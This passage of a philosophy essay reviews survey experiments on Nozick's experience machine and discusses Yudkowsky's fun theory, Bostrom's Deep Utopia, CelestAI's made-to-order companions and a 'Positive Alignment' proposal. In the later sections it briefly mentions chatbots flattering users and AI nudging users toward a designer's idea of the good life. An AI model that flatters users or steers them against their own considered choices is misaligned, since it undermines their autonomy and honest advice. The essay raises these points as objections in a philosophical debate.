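Nozick relied on his readers' reactions, and researchers have since tested how much those reactions depend on the way he told the story. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives so far in an experience machine, and to say whether they wanted to leave it. One group learned nothing about their real lives. Another learned that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

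De Brigard thought the answers showed status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. But his version didn't remove the bias, because the machine was now the status quo. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to balance the bias by asking what would be best for Boris, a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had enjoyed the machine far more.

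Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, suspected that Boris's extra pleasure was determining people's answers, so he told his participants that Boris would be equally happy either way. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked about a very enjoyable machine that contained no real people, only improved copies of the user's favourite people. He told some participants that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of reach.

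| Study | Choice | People | Chose the machine | What the version controls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Enter Nozick's original machine | 79 | 16% | Nothing; this is the comparison |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay, or leave for an unknown life | 24 | 46% | Reality as the status quo |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay, or leave for prison | 24 | 87% | The same, with a bad real life |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay, or leave for Monaco | 24 | 50% | The same, with a luxurious real life |
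| Weijers (2014) | Advise Boris, who is happier in the machine | 82 | 54.5% | Status quo on either side, and attachment to one's own life |
| Rowland | Advise Boris, who is equally happy in both | 81 | Under 10% | The same, and extra pleasure |
| Weijers (2018) | Enter a machine without real people | 140 | 42% | Worries about malfunction and duties to others |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, after family and friends have gone | 101 | 68% | The same, and the loss of existing relationships |

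De Brigard's groups were small. The 54% who chose an unknown real life were 13 of 24 people, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Weijers also noticed that leaving the machine would mean losing everyone the student had known there, so a student who chose to stay might have been thinking of her friends.

Status quo bias also explains only part of the gap between Nozick's original and the balanced version of Boris. Weijers tested intermediate versions and found that rewording the story to remove distractions accounted for 16 points of the gap, asking about a stranger for 12, and splitting the stranger's life between the machine and reality for another 12. The split therefore produced less than a third of the difference.

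Rowland's result looks like a contradiction of Weijers's, but both can be right. Let r be what living in reality is worth to someone and g the extra pleasure the machine offers. She should choose reality if

r > g

Rowland offered participants a simulated life with no more pleasure than their real one, so even a slight preference for reality was enough for them to choose it. Weijers offered much more pleasure in the simulation, and his participants split roughly evenly between the two. Many of them may have thought that reality matters, but that this much extra pleasure matters more.

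For the same reason, Rowland's 90% can't show how much people value reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the freebie problem. Someone who thought there was only a 1% chance that reality mattered should still choose it if they give up nothing by doing so. Rowland also didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference.

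Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested a pill as well as a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29% of their participants chose the machine, while 53% chose the pill. The pill removes the tank and the wires, but it also leaves the person in touch with the world. She keeps her real friends and job, and merely feels better about them. More people may therefore have chosen the pill because they care about reality, not because they object to machines.

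The most relevant comparison for Idris is between Weijers's last two versions. Support for the machine rose by 26 points when family and friends were out of reach, so many people seem to value reality in large part for the people they share it with.

### What a survey can show about value

A majority can't settle what makes a life good. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that a monk is making a mistake. The better argument from Nozick's experience machine is that reality's value best explains why so many people care about reality for its own sake. Surveys can test other explanations. If the same person refuses to enter the machine when she starts outside it and refuses to leave when she starts inside, her refusal to enter is poor evidence that reality is valuable.

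Some participants also don't accept the story's rules. In Weijers's study, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine worried about things the story excludes, such as a breakdown. Without them, roughly 44 people refused and 13 accepted, so 77% still refused, and these worries alone don't explain the majority. Others, such as the participant who said he had responsibilities to other people, may have been answering a moral question rather than the one asked, which was what would be best for themselves.

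Philosophers don't seem to be much better at avoiding these biases. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence against the claim that their training protects them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their answers across different versions of the thought experiment were only slightly more consistent than other people's.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the possible explanations and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. That is some evidence that life in a simulated setting needn't be empty. But other people control the characters in Second Life, so a user who makes friends there has real friends.

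The surveys have therefore weakened Nozick's argument without establishing hedonism. If we can't safely infer that reality matters from a majority refusing the experience machine, we also can't safely infer that only pleasure matters from a majority accepting it.

### Why a perfect life might be dull

Even with real friends, Idris has to fill two hundred years. Prime Intellect's immortals could have almost anything they asked for, and some took up dying painfully as a pastime. In a series of essays from 2008 and 2009 on what he called fun theory, Yudkowsky tried to work out what would keep such a life worth living.

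Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "High Challenge" that people want the right kind of difficulty rather than none. Nobody would play a computer game that showed the victory screen as soon as it loaded. In "Complex Novelty" he discussed Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who lives in a computer and can rewrite his own interests. For a time Peer loves making table legs on a lathe, and he has more than 160,000 of them in a warehouse.

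Peer chose this passion and satisfies it completely, so on a simple desire theory he could hardly be better off. Yudkowsky thought a future like this would be sad, because Peer has stopped learning anything that matters. Yudkowsky wanted people to keep facing problems that taught them something new, and to keep their capacity to get bored because it pushes them towards such problems. CelestAI would remove a pony's boredom if the pony asked, and would then have one less reason to provide anything new.

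Yudkowsky's argument is stronger as a warning against removing boredom from everybody by default, but it doesn't show that Peer is wrong about his own life. Yudkowsky was describing values he thought most humans have, and plenty of people garden or knit for decades without wanting to move on to mathematics. By most accounts, a machine that imposed novelty on a contented knitter would make her life worse.

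Other essays concern how much a superintelligence should do. In "Free to Optimize", Yudkowsky suggested that it might improve the background rules of people's lives and leave the outcomes to them. For example, it could make sure that nobody in Idris's town died of cancer, but leave the band to get better by its own efforts. In "Amputation of Destiny", he complained that the humans in Banks's Culture are minor characters, because the Minds could do everything important without them. He would rather such beings not live among people, at least at first.

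### When machines do every task better

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do if technology had solved all their practical problems. Losing paid work would be the milder change, because people without jobs could still exercise, raise children and learn Italian. But a pill could keep them fit, a machine could be a more patient parent than they are, and another could put Italian straight into their brains. Most of what people now do in their spare time would lose at least part of its point too.

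Bostrom suggests several things that could still make her life good. She could feel pleasure without being useful, and she could have experiences worth having, such as understanding a proof or looking at something beautiful. She could also do things for their own sake and take up artificial purposes. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golf, for example, requires players to hit the ball to the hole with a club, even though they could carry it there.

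An artificial purpose may feel thin to someone who knows she adopted it just to have a purpose. Bostrom also considers purposes that depend on other people and their traditions. If June wants a song written by her brother Idris, a machine can't satisfy her wish, even with a better song. So Idris has a reason to write one, and no amount of technology removes that reason.

Puppets can't want things as June does, so a town of them couldn't give Idris this kind of purpose, although it could make him believe he had it. It would also be a mistake to rest a whole life on such wants, because a man whose only use is that his sister likes his songs depends heavily on her.

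### Friends made to order

Even a wise and generous machine could also damage people's pride by outperforming them at everything, according to the essay that called Iceman's retraction of *Friendship Is Optimal* premature. People would have to live with their own inferiority, and they might do so alone, because they would have little reason to put up with each other when better company was available.

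The essay argues that CelestAI's solution is to hide the problem. CelestAI could keep everyone company itself, but people would resent looking all day at something better than they are. So it gives each uploaded person a circle of companions, meant to be the ideal supporting cast for that person's life. Among these companions, the person can forget that CelestAI is behind everything. The essay concludes that this would probably work.

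People already protect their pride in a similar way. A village guitarist compares himself with the other guitarists in the village, not the best in the world. In "Dunbar's Function", another of the fun theory essays, Yudkowsky suggested that smaller communities might help people who compare themselves with billions of others because of television. But the guitarist knows that better players exist, and nobody chose his neighbours because they play worse than he does. Idris would probably feel humiliated to learn that CelestAI had made his bandmates slightly less talented than him so that he could shine.

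Apart from any wrong to the companions themselves, made-to-order friends could make people worse at living with anyone else. Yudkowsky raised a related objection in "Interpersonal Entanglement" to replacing human partners with ones designed to please. Idris and June have to negotiate whose turn it is to cook. A companion made to love cooking would end the argument, but they would each lose some practice in taking another person seriously.

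The essay may overestimate how much people mind being outdone. Chess computers have been stronger than the world champion for decades, and millions of people still enjoy playing each other without avoiding the computers, which they use to look up their mistakes afterwards. But a chess computer doesn't also outdo people in the rest of their lives, for example at comforting their children.

### Aiming at flourishing

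If satisfying people's wants can leave out part of a good life, a designer might aim at a good life directly. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose this for AI systems in general. They work at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, which leaves a large range of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". For example, a chatbot can refuse to help build a weapon and still tell a man what he wants to hear about a quarrel with his sister.

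They compare this with psychology, which studied illness for most of the twentieth century and later began to study what makes people thrive. They want AI systems to remain safe while actively supporting flourishing, which in the research they cite covers health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. They hope systems with these aims would be less prone to flattery in the first place, so developers wouldn't have to correct their faults one at a time. This hope rests partly on evidence that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms in people, which is very different from evidence about training language models.

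The obvious objection is that this brings back somebody else's view of the good. Suppose a woman lives alone and likes it. A chatbot that treats close relationships as part of flourishing may keep suggesting that she join a choir, and count it as a success when she gives in. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system with hidden assumptions about the good life could push users towards a narrow set of values in the name of benevolence.

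Their answer is "consented guidance". A user may authorise a system to help her live up to her own higher-order goals, much as Frankfurt's first addict would welcome help with his craving, or she may choose one that simply follows instructions. They also want many institutions and communities to oversee AI, so that no single company decides what flourishing means.

This helps, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. If a user may choose any conception of flourishing, including Peer's table legs, the system is satisfying her wants about her own life, and objective goods no longer play a part. If it refuses to serve some conceptions, somebody has ruled them out for her. Laukkonen and colleagues don't want systems to satisfy preferences regardless of whether they are appropriate, so they seem to accept some limits, but they also want users and communities to decide. Users and communities can disagree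 too. A strict religious community might adapt a chatbot to its own idea of a good life, and a girl who wanted to leave would have to get her advice from that chatbot.

Many users will also never state a conception of flourishing, and the system still has to decide how to treat them. It could use a list of objective goods to choose what to ask about. If the woman mentions that she spent the weekend alone, the chatbot could ask whether she enjoyed it. It can drop the subject if she says she did, or tell her about the choir if she says there is nobody left to visit.
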